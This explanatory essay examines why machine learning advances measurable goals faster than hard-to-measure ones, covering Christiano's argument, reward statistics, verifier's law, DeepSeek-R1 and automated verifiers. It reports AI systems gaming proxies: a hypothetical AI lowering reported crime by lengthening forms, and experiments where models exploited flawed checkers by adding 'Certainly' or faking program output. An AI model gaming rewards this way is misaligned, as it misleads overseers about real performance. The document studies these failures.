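# Why machine learning makes measurable, fast-feedback goals easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones

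## The claim that machine learning favours measurable goals

In machine learning, engineers give a computer examples of a task or a way to score attempts at it, instead of writing out the steps, and an algorithm adjusts a program until its results improve. The method works best where someone can tell quickly, cheaply and accurately how well an attempt went, for example whether a move won the game or a piece of code passed its tests. Many things people care about have no such score. Researchers in AI safety call these hard-to-measure goals, and since 2019 they have argued over whether machine learning advances them more slowly than measurable goals, and for how long.

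Discussions of this claim usually start with an argument by Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He made the argument in the first half of a 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*, and did not claim it was new.

### Bob's vote

Christiano gives the example of someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. That person can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work, or build a good predictive model of his behaviour and search for the action most likely to get him to vote for Alice. Either way, the result comes soon and is easy to check.

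Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice means working out whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano argues that trial and error cannot do this. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. They still need data, but they must also understand what to learn from it.

It is hard to say what result the helper should record. Bob's vote doesn't show whether he was helped well, since good help might lead him to vote either way. His thanks show only that he feels helped. The state of the country four years later depends on Alice, her rivals and a lot of luck, and nobody can see how the country would have fared under her opponent.

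Christiano lists five pairs of goals with this shape, and credits the first to Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading a person | Helping that person work out what is true |
| Making a person feel less uncertain | Adding to what the person knows about the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction a person reports | Helping the person live a good life |
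| Bringing down reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

The goals on the left often serve as proxies, which people optimize in place of the goals they stand for. This is often harmless, because the proxy and the real goal improve together. A police force that prevents burglaries will also receive fewer reports of burglary. Proxies cause problems when there is an easier way to improve the measure than to achieve the real goal. Donald Hobson, in a comment under the post, imagined an AI system that cuts reported crime by making the report form longer, though he thought people would quickly notice.

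The goals on the right are hard to measure for different reasons. Prevented crimes leave no record, but with enough time a criminologist can estimate their number by comparing similar districts. More time wouldn't settle what a good life is for a particular person, because people disagree about what would count as one. The argument applies to both kinds of goal, since neither gives a training algorithm a fast and accurate score for each attempt.

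### Where the goal enters training

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training shapes the model's policy, the rule it uses to turn inputs into outputs or actions. Models usually involve some randomness, so a policy assigns a probability to each possible output.

Developers of language models typically begin with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's weights to make that word more probable. The comparison gives an immediate, exact score, but the score measures only how well the model predicts text.

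Reinforcement learning uses the same loop with a different kind of score. The model attempts a task and receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In outcome-based training, the reward depends only on the result of the attempt, not on the steps that led to it.

Put Bob's case through this loop. A developer has a model write messages to eight undecided voters and sets the reward at 1 for each voter who then pledges to support Alice and 0 for each who doesn't. Three of them pledge. A simple version of the algorithm subtracts the average reward, 3/8, from each score, which leaves the three successful messages with +0.625 and the five others with −0.375. The weights then move according to this rule:

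change in weights ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the information the model has about the voter, y is the message, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gave to that message. The reward is r, and b is the average reward. The last term, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to move the weights to make that message more likely. The update makes the message more likely if the multiplier is positive and less likely if it is negative.

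After enough rounds, the model becomes good at getting pledges. The goal enters the formula only through r, and no term measures Alice's merits or whether the voters understand their choice any better than before. The algorithm strengthens whichever kind of message wins more pledges, whether honest or flattering. A developer who wanted to train for Bob's understanding would need a different r, and it is far from obvious what that would be.

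### Three claims that people run together

Measurable goals are easier for everybody to pursue, with or without machine learning. This is the least controversial part of the argument, since it assumes only that people learn from feedback and respond to incentives. Sam Clarke gives two examples that don't involve machine learning in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), a longer treatment of Christiano's post. One is CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and whose figures feed into officers' promotion and pay. Clarke, citing a podcast, writes that in one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40%. His other example is the pressure on academics to publish, which he thinks does some harm but may well do more good.

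Christiano also claims that machine learning *widens* the gap. Hard-to-measure goals may well get easier to pursue too, but he claims that measurable ones get easier faster, because machine learning lets people test a huge number of strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions. Tobias Baumann asked in the comments why powerful AI should make an old human problem worse. Christiano answered that "ML" largely refers to a few technologies of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works", along with those that pick whichever option a prediction favours.

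That answer explains why machine learning should help with measurable goals, but not why it should help less with hard-to-measure ones. The argument also needs the premise that skill gained by training against a score carries over only partly to goals that were not scored. Without it, a model that learned to reason well by solving checkable problems might reason just as well about whether Bob should vote for Alice.

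When Clarke restates the claim that machine learning favours easy-to-measure goals, he also assumes that nobody has a satisfactory technical solution to intent alignment. Christiano told Daniel Filan in an interview that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its users want it to do. The assumption is important because if developers could reliably make a capable model try to help Bob think, it would matter much less that they had trained its abilities on something else. In a footnote, however, Clarke worries that the scenario could happen even if intent alignment were solved.

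The claim could be circular. If "solving intent alignment" simply means being able to get a model to pursue hard-to-measure goals, then the claim is only that such goals are hard to pursue until someone finds a way to pursue them. For the claim to mean more than that, its defenders have to show that ordinary training does not produce the right aim as a by-product.

Baumann mainly questioned whether the gap would persist as models become general. He accepted that current systems struggled with goals that are hard to measure or to represent in a computer, but saw this as a limitation of current methods. He thought general intelligence should be able to optimize hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI does not necessarily have an advantage on easily measured goals, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He added that overcoming the limitation requires,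 in some real sense, solving alignment.

The claim that the problem persists as models become more general therefore needs a premise about what the models aim at. A general model may well contain accurate information about what would help Bob, since the subject comes up constantly in human writing. The claim is that training which rewarded the model only for pledges does not teach it to act on that information. Greater generality makes the information more accurate without necessarily changing what the model uses it for.

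Much of the confusion in the debate comes from supporting one of these claims with evidence for another. The claim that machine learning widens the gap is enough to predict that, under present methods, AI will improve faster at writing code that passes tests than at giving wise advice. Predicting that the imbalance will outlast present methods also requires the premise about aims. Concluding that people will end up worse served on the goals they care about requires an assumption outside all three claims, that people will keep relying on proxies after the proxies stop tracking those goals.

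### Why this axis, and why now?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an early reply on the forum LessWrong, questioned why measurability deserved special attention. Deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks, had other weaknesses at the end of the 2010s. It needed massive datasets and seemed relatively poor at learning cause and effect. The reply gave the example of a country's GDP, which is easy to measure every year but yields a few hundred data points at most, far too few for deep learning. One might therefore expect AI to advance microeconomics and neglect macroeconomics, and one could tell a worrying story about that imbalance too, or about any of the other weaknesses.

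The GDP example is a good one, but it weakens the claim less than it seems to. A training algorithm needs a score for each attempt. GDP figures don't provide that, because they come out once a quarter and mix the effect of one policy with everything else going on in the economy. If "easy to measure" strictly means that every attempt gets a quick and accurate result, then GDP growth is a hard-to-measure goal for anyone trying out economic policies, and the complaint about data is partly a complaint about measurement.

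Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave a different answer in the comments under the critique. He expected the other limits to fade as deep learning improved. He found the shortage of data the most convincing rival explanation, but thought it would matter less with self-supervised learning, where the training signal comes from the data itself, as in next-word prediction. This has held up fairly well. Language models trained on general text can now pick up many new tasks from a handful of examples, while earlier systems needed a large labelled dataset for each one.

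These limits also differ in kind. Too little data and a weak grasp of causes both restrict what a model can do, and developers can address them with more text, more computing power or better architectures. Measurability restricts what developers can select for. If they train a model on pledges, making it more capable does not change what it is trained to produce.

In the comments on Christiano's post, John Maxwell suggested that developers could try many measurements and find out which generalizes best, or choose the action that looks good on the widest variety of them. This would probably help, because a trick that raises one number often fails to raise ten. But to find out which measurement generalizes best, developers would have to compare them all with some standard, and the natural one is the hard-to-measure goal itself. Jan Kulveit was hopeful for another reason. He wrote that human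 values might be a complex combination of easily measured goals and models of the world, in which case a rich enough set of proxies could represent them, though he said he didn't know.

The other main objection in the critique is historical. In the late 1940s George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to problems that consist of linear equations and limits. It made a wide class of problems solvable, and Dantzig tried it on his own diet, promising to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He gave up a few rounds later. The critic thinks people generally try new methods on everything, notice where they fail, and stop. The age of the algorithm did not crowd out love, honour and justice, as somebody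 in 1950 might have feared it would.

Shah replied that Christiano's scenario concerns a world in which AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, more than 90% by his guess, and that this has little historical precedent. Another commenter pointed out that early algorithms only made recommendations that people could ignore, whereas the systems Christiano had in mind act with some autonomy.

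Dantzig caught the error because anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is not a sensible diet. His judgment was a quick, easy and accurate check on the proxy. Bob has no such check on a conversation that leaves him confident but misinformed, because it feels to him much like one that helped. Dantzig's story is therefore reassuring about proxies that fail obviously, but offers little reassurance about those whose failures are hard to notice.

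Another problem with the simplex objection is that it doesn't refute the claim that machine learning widens the gap between measurable goals and the rest. Simplex made one class of problems far easier and left most others about as hard as before, which is the kind of widening Christiano describes. The history does show that people can use such a lopsided tool without losing interest in the things it can't do, which counts against the conclusion that measurable goals will displace the others.

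Shah expected deep learning models to become able to do what people mean and not just what they measure, so his reply was not a defence of Christiano's position. In it, he named measurability only as the limit most likely to remain. In a comment on Christiano's post, he said he somewhat expected the problem to be solved by default. Christiano's argument seemed to him to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, even though people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it.

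This is a serious reason to doubt that the gap will persist, though its first part is stronger than its second. A model might learn from human language what people mean by a request, and act on that even where nobody has scored the result. The gap would then narrow without anyone inventing a new measurement. Using AI to improve human reasoning depends more on solving the original problem. A tool that makes people reason better has to help them work out what is true, which is the first hard-to-measure goal in Christiano's table, and its developers would still have to decide what to reward.

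## What trial and error needs from a score

The reward *r* in the training rule can be any number a developer chooses, but a model learns far more from some numbers than from others. Most of the difference comes from four properties of the score: noise, delay, resource use and correlation with the goal. Noise is random variation that gives equally good attempts different scores. Delay is the time between an attempt and its score. Resource use is the money, labour or computing power needed to produce each score. Correlation is 1 if the score and the goal rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if a high score gives no information about the goal.

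A voter's pledge is quick and cheap to collect and fairly clear-cut, but it correlates only weakly with how well the voter understands the choice. A long interview by an expert a year later would correlate much more strongly, but it would be slow and expensive. Simple arithmetic shows how much each drawback matters, and why a developer who cares only about the voter's understanding may still do better by scoring pledges.

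### Noise and delay

Suppose a campaign has two scripts for talking with undecided voters, and a test of how well a voter understands the election. Voters differ a lot on any such test, whichever script they heard, so ten conversations with each script would settle very little. Statisticians express the difference between the scripts in units of this ordinary variation between people, the standard deviation. If the better script raises the average by d standard deviations, the number of voters the campaign needs for each script is

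n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the scripts are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the campaign an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) rounded the constant up to 16 to make it easier to remember. Because d is squared, detecting half the difference takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 voters per script. Most improvements to an already decent script are smaller, and detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,570 voters per script, or 3,140 in all.

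Delay also limits the number of comparisons. If the campaign can hold all 3,140 conversations at once and read the result after a minute, it has time for 525,600 comparisons in a year, each starting from the winner of the last, but it has time for only one if the result takes a year to appear. No campaign would get near half a million, since it would need about 1.65 billion conversations, but a program that plays a game against itself can generate as many games as it needs. If the campaign can hold only one conversation at a time, it can make 167 comparisons a year when each result takes a minute, and one every 3,140 years when each result takes a year.

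Running more attempts in parallel reduces noise, because averages over more people are steadier, but it doesn't shorten the delay. A campaign that tested a hundred scripts over the same year would still have to wait until the year ended to write new ones based on the winners. Slow outcomes also tend to be noisy, since many other things happen to a voter in a year.

Training algorithms take a small step after every batch of attempts without running a significance test. The steps are often in a slightly wrong direction, and the algorithms rely on the errors cancelling out over thousands of them, so the 1,570 figure doesn't apply to each update. But the square in the formula still applies. Real improvement accumulates in proportion to the number of readings and random error in proportion to its square root, so an effect half as large still takes four times as many readings.

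Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to reinforcement learning when every attempt is simply right or wrong. Take a checker that rewards 90% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones. The difference, 0.6, is known as Youden's index, or J. In their model the probability p of a wrong attempt changes over time as

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² (1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is above zero, wrong attempts die out eventually, and a noisier checker only makes this slower. At zero the model drifts, and below zero training makes it worse. When the researchers trained a small language model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

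Other experiments had mostly similar results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a model that was trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions and still reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. Random noise increases the number of scores needed for training, but a developer who can collect enough of them cheaply can usually overcome it.

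### Why a poorer measure can win

The cost of each score limits how many a developer can afford. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of how researchers score robots, argues that the source of the judgment determines what a score costs, how often a developer can get one and how much it can prove. This applies well beyond robotics.

Suppose the campaign can pay a panel of experts to assess ten scripts, and the panel measures the goal perfectly. For the same money, the campaign can test 1,000 scripts with a quick questionnaire that has a correlation of only 0.5 with the panel's verdict. If script quality follows a bell curve, picking the best of ten with the panel gains 1.54 standard deviations over the mean on average. The top script of 1,000 on the questionnaire scores 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average. Because the correlation is 0.5, its expected gain in quality is half that,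 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62, which is slightly more than the gain from the panel.

The questionnaire does slightly better, even though it misjudges most individual scripts, because it lets the campaign choose from many more of them. The best script's lead is then so large that even half of it is more than the lead the panel can find.

A developer can make up for a mediocre measure by testing many more candidates, but hardly for a bad one, because the best candidate's lead over the average grows very slowly with the number of candidates. It is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 candidates and 4.9 for a million. To match the panel's ten scripts, a questionnaire with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 570, and one with a correlation of 0.3 needs about four million.

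Machine learning makes attempts easier to produce, which helps most when they are also easy to score. If the panel's fee stays the same, the panel still reads only ten scripts, even when a machine can write a million in an afternoon. So a person who sincerely wants voters to understand the election has good reason to use the questionnaire, and that reason grows stronger as scripts become easier to produce.

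### When the highest scores mislead

The figure of 1.62 depends on assuming that score and goal are jointly normal. This roughly means that both follow bell curves and that the same fraction of a lead in score carries over to the goal, however large the lead is. The assumption might fit ordinary scripts well but fail completely for the most extreme ones.

Suppose one script in a thousand is a trick that scores six standard deviations above average on the questionnaire but is only average at informing voters. Such tricks lower the correlation only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. But a search through 1,000 scripts has a 63% chance of including at least one, and whenever it does, it picks a trick. The average gain drops from 1.62 to about 0.60, well below the panel's 1.54. A search through ten scripts would include a trick only 1% of the time.

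The campaign would therefore learn very little from a test on a few dozen ordinary scripts about whether its questionnaire can withstand a search through thousands. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result. It shows that the accuracy a developer can reach with an imperfect checker depends on how the checker performs at its strictest settings, where it accepts almost no wrong answers, and that small-scale measurements can't predict this performance.

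Training adds a further problem because it makes whatever scored well more common in the next round. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals and tampered with the checker. Moderate random errors delayed training but barely changed the final accuracy. Accuracy ended up lower when the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With "Certainly" as the word, the models mostly went on doing correct arithmetic and put "Certainly" in front of it. Accuracy then levelled off, since right and wrong answers now earned the same reward. With "python", the models learned to write what looked like a computer program and make up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi's figures for this experiment, accuracy was 86% with a correct checker, 64% with "Certainly" and under 1% with "python".

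You can't distinguish noise from a poor correlation in a single score, because either can give a bad attempt a high score. They differ over many scores, because a model can't learn to cause random errors but can learn to exploit a systematic one, such as by writing "python". More data therefore reduces the effect of noise but makes a systematic flaw worse. The checker's initial error rate was also a poor predictor of whether training would fail, since Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse with checkers that had made very few false acceptances at first.

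They planted these flaws on purpose, and natural ones can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested real software test suites that let some wrong programs through, and found that training did not make such programs more common on average. However, close to half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks.

### Gain per unit of time

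Most projects search more than once. They keep the best attempts, produce variations on them and search again. Breeders of crops and cattle have long used a formula for this kind of repeated selection, which *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* sets out in symbols and which in words is

gain per unit of time = selection intensity × accuracy × spread / cycle length

Selection intensity is how far above average the chosen candidates score, such as the 3.24 given earlier. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the goal. Spread is how much the candidates really differ, and cycle length is the time one round takes.

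The campaign gains 1.62 standard deviations a day if it searches with its questionnaire once a day, but only 1.54 a year if it waits a year for a perfect measure of ten scripts. Even with a questionnaire whose correlation was only 0.05, it would gain 0.16 a day, or 59 standard deviations a year.

The 59 is not a credible estimate, because the formula describes one round and multiplying it by 365 assumes that accuracy and spread stay the same. Each round uses up some of the variation that raises both the questionnaire score and the goal, so a larger share of what remains raises only the score. Fast cycles give a proxy a large early advantage, but they also bring the project sooner to the point where the proxy stops being informative.

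Cycle length deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs* argues that faster cycles can be the most efficient way to speed up progress, because investment in the other factors has diminishing returns. Selection intensity is one example. In the calculations for a macadamia breeding programme in *Genomic selection and genetic gain for nut yield*, keeping the top 2.5% of seedlings gives an intensity of 2.34, and keeping the top 1% raises it only to 2.67.

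In machine learning, whether training starts at all often depends on the spread of scores. If all eight attempts at a task score 0, none of them differs from the average, so every multiplier in the training rule is 0 and the model learns nothing. *T1* (2026) describes this happening to an agent trained on long tasks in a computer terminal. Many tasks were too hard to complete, so a reward for complete success was zero almost every time. The developers then rewarded the agent for each requirement it met, which let it learn from tasks it couldn't yet finish.

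Making a score match the goal more closely can make rewards rarer. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports training a model against software that checks mathematically whether a program meets a written specification. Such a checker is almost free of noise, but the specifications were sometimes so weak that a program could satisfy them without doing what anyone wanted. When the researchers kept only faithful, demanding specifications, the score tracked the goal better, but far fewer attempts earned any reward. The final model had a success rate of 9.7% on new problems.

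### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

In 2025 two AI researchers published short essays that turned considerations like these into general claims about what AI will learn. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, listed five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on which solutions are good, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check has low noise, and the score is continuous, meaning it can rank many solutions to one problem. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, asked how far an AI system can practise a task, which requires that it can start again (the task is resettable), make many attempts (efficient) and get an automatic reward for each (rewardable).

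| What training needs | Wei | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise | Objective truth, low noise | – |
| Short delay | Fast to verify | Efficient |
| Cheap readings | Scalable to verify | Resettable, efficient, rewardable |
| High correlation with the goal | Low noise, as he defines it | – |
| Visible spread between attempts | Continuous reward | – |

Wei's example of a problem that meets all his conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A computer can check any proposed arrangement immediately, and the score is the size of the outer hexagon, which is exactly what the problem asks to minimize, so a better score always means a better solution. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, works on problems of this type. Wei's example at the opposite extreme is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a second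 to propose but years to test.

His "low noise" condition requires a check to be "as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible", which combines noise and correlation. The experiments with "Certainly" and "python" show why it helps to treat them separately. A developer who mistakes a systematic flaw for noise will add more data, which will entrench the flaw.

Objective truth is similarly ambiguous. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats lasting disagreement between raters as noise, because the same answer earns a different reward depending on who rates it. Averaging over more raters would remove this noise, but the average opinion of what a good life is, for instance, could be a poor guide to what a good life is for a particular person.

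Karpathy's conditions don't include correlation. Among the verifiable tasks on which AI progresses rapidly, he names mathematics, code and "amount of time spent watching videos". A video platform can measure viewing time instantly and almost perfectly, but viewing time is a much weaker measure of whether people were glad they watched. Winning Bob's vote would count as verifiable in the same way. This use of the word is reasonable in an account of what AI can optimize, but readers will expect too much if they take "verifiable" to mean that someone has verified the thing people want.

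Wei points out that preparation can also make a task verifiable. For example, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. This preparation costs money, so which tasks become verifiable depends partly on where someone expects a return.

### How much of a law is verifier's law?

Wei sums up his argument in what he calls verifier's law, which is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

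His best argument is that when checks are quick, plentiful and accurate, a neural network can take many training steps and learn a lot from each. The arithmetic above supports this and shows that the differences can be enormous.

Wei's other argument is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, have been easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them so far. This is weak evidence for a law about verifiability. As Wei himself notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are too few of them to show whether AI does worse on hard-to-verify tasks.

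AI companies' training choices make the comparison even harder to interpret. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarizes a 2026 talk in which Karpathy says that a model's abilities also depend on what laboratories happen to put into its training. He gives the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as an example. If companies train mostly on checkable tasks, models will be better at those even if the same effort would have improved them just as much at other tasks.

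Wei's prediction that AI will solve everything checkable is an assertion, and Alperen Keles, a programmer whose earlier writing Wei recommends, disputes it. *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet* (Keles, 2025) gives the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Anyone can check an answer by multiplying, but there is no way to tell how close a wrong answer was, so earlier attempts don't help improve later ones. Keles concludes that the limit is "verifiable progress". He goes too far in writing that no known method is essentially better than brute force, since mathematicians have found far faster ones, though they are still too slow for the very large numbers used in cryptography. His main point still holds, and it is close to Wei's condition of continuous reward, so the example refutes Wei's one-sentence law more than the five conditions behind it. Wei could also reply that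 the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", but that qualification could excuse almost any failure.

Wei's essay doesn't define "proportional". It gives no unit for ease of training or for verifiability, and no rule for combining the five conditions into one number. The formula for gain per unit of time suggests what such a rule might look like. Gain is proportional to accuracy and inversely proportional to cycle length, but it is far from proportional to the number of checks a developer can run, since going from a thousand candidates to a million raises selection intensity by only half. Because the factors multiply, the gain is zero if any of them is zero.

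*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures verifiability more simply, by what it costs a person to check the result, and says a task is safe to automate only if that cost stays below some limit. By this measure, a task is more verifiable if its result costs less to check. The measure works less well for harms that take years to appear, like those of thalidomide, one of the paper's examples. In that case, chemists were unaware of the harm largely because it had not yet had time to appear.

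*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure how well work tasks suit reinforcement learning. The study used language models to rate 17,951 tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features that should make reinforcement learning easier, including how the result would be verified and how soon feedback arrives. Tasks that require a body score zero. For the others, the index is the unweighted average of the eight ratings, rescaled from 0 to 100.

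Because the index averages its ratings, a task can score high even if it lacks something that training needs. A task with the lowest possible rating for verification and the highest for everything else would get 87.5 out of 100, although a training algorithm would have almost nothing to learn from. Such extreme cases are probably rare, because the ratings mostly rise and fall together. But the index puts mental health counsellors and marriage therapists 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, even though the rating instructions use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of something professionals dispute. This is partly because manual jobs with many zeros lower the median. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared the index with actual automation.

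A more direct test would compare how much models improve on many tasks, given the same training effort, with how easy each task is to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) comes fairly close. It found that, across a range of tasks, language models judged solutions more accurately on the tasks they also solved more accurately. But it measured the accuracy of finished models, not how fast they improved, and an easy task would raise both accuracies even if verifier's law were false.

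## Training against automatic checkers

Grading attempts with a program removes most of the noise, delay and cost. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is based on this idea. A program called a verifier compares each attempt with a reference answer, runs it against tests or checks it as a formal proof. The result becomes the reward, without anyone judging the attempt's overall quality.

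### One round of training

Suppose the problem is a competition question whose answer is 204. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The verifier reads the final answer in each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is 204 and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each solution, which compares its reward with the rewards of the whole group:

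A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of solution i, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The numerator is the same r − b as in the training rule for messages to voters, but that rule did not divide it by the standard deviation.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right solution gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two right solutions more likely, word by word, and the six wrong ones less likely. Because the verifier checked only the final answer, the update also makes mistakes in a right solution more likely and good reasoning in a wrong one less likely.

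Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results. A single correct solution among eight gets +2.65, while seven correct ones get only +0.38 each. There is still no signal if all eight fail or all eight succeed, so a model learns only from problems it solves some of the time. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight will contain a correct solution only about 8% of the time.

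The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older algorithm, PPO, gets its baseline from a second model, usually about as large as the first, that learns to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't use a second model but needs several attempts at each problem, which is worthwhile when checking them takes almost no compute. The full version also limits how much one update can change the probability of a solution, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

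### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known early example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it from a pretrained model without giving it human examples of how to reason. Its reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. One part rewarded accuracy. The model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a simple rule could check it, and its programs had to pass a set of tests. The other part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between two markers.

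During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although the reward didn't measure any of this.

Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in total. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts. At one minute per attempt, a person working full time would need 44 years to mark them all.

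Mathematics and programming also suited this loop for two other reasons. People had already written answer keys and software tests for other purposes, and the pretrained model had read a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo, Yang and colleagues write that this reading let the model produce plausible solutions from the start, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Without that pretraining, most groups would have contained only failures.

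The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published that September, reports that the method was limited by the difficulty of building a dependable reward for tasks such as writing. For tasks without one, Guo and colleagues relied on human-annotated examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

The final model, R1, was not much better at software engineering than its predecessor. Tests for software engineering tasks existed, but they took so long to run that the developers did little large-scale reinforcement learning on those tasks.

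Other models have long since overtaken R1, but its training method spread quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce it, lists projects that used different algorithms and very different amounts of data, from 5,000 problems to 130,000. Most kept R1's basic reward for a correct answer in the right format.

### Building tasks that come with a checker

Answer keys and existing tests cover only a small part of what people do on computers, so developers now build checkable tasks on purpose. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary office software through the screen, and an automated pipeline that produces its training tasks. Each task has an instruction, a computer in a starting state E₀, and a verifier R that inspects the computer after the agent has finished. The pipeline also produces a reference state E*, in which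 the task is complete. Every task has to satisfy a simple rule:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

Suppose an agent is told to add up the March invoices and save the total in a new file. If the verifier accepted the computer's initial state, the agent would be rewarded for doing nothing. If it rejected a correct file, an agent could do the job properly and still get no reward.

The rule is necessary but weak. A verifier that checked only for a new file with the right name would satisfy it, regardless of the number in the file. Tencent's team acknowledges that the reference state and the verifier can share an oversight, so their pipeline creates the two separately. A generator builds the computer and the reference state, and another agent writes the verifier from the task description without knowing how the generator reached that state.

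The pipeline then runs two more tests on each verifier. First, it changes a successful result into a plausible but wrong one, such as a total that omits one invoice, and the verifier should reject the altered result. Second, it creates a different but legitimate result, perhaps a total that comes from a formula instead of a typed number, and the verifier should accept it. If the verifier fails either test, its task goes to repair and has to pass all the checks again.

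If an instruction turns out to be ambiguous, a repair can change it as well as the verifier. This makes the tasks fairer, but it probably also tilts the collection towards requests with one clear meaning. The team describes a similar bias in automated production, which tends to produce too many short tasks in a single application because they are the easiest to set up. The team has to rebalance the collection deliberately. So even when every task has a checker, the collection still tends to favour the tasks that are easiest to score.

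*UI-Mate* subtracts an average from each reward but, unlike the formula above, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing exaggerates small differences when nearly all attempts end the same way. Its developers also discard any group in which every attempt had the same outcome. After training on filtered examples and then on tasks with verifiers, their 27-billion-parameter model fully completed 41.0% of a set of 100 long office tasks, compared with 23.3% for the model they started from.

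### What the tests leave out

DeepSeek's checker had limits even in mathematics. R1-Zero's reward depended only on the answer and the formatting markers, so it did not favour reasoning that people could follow. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly less accurate.

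Software has many more requirements that tests don't cover. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, examined them in two studies of patches (proposed changes to a program's code). In the first, *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The people who originally did this work had written tests for it, which the agent couldn't see. Its patches passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project's main version.

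| Problem with the patch | Among 4 that passed the tests | Among 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems of quality | 2 | 7 |

The tests were a useful guide to whether a patch did its main job: three of the four patches that passed did, and none of the eleven that failed did. But passing the tests was little guide to the other four problems. In one case, the agent wrote a function for splitting text that contains emoji. The function passed every test and was functionally identical to the human version, but it was wordier, duplicated something the project already had, and lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

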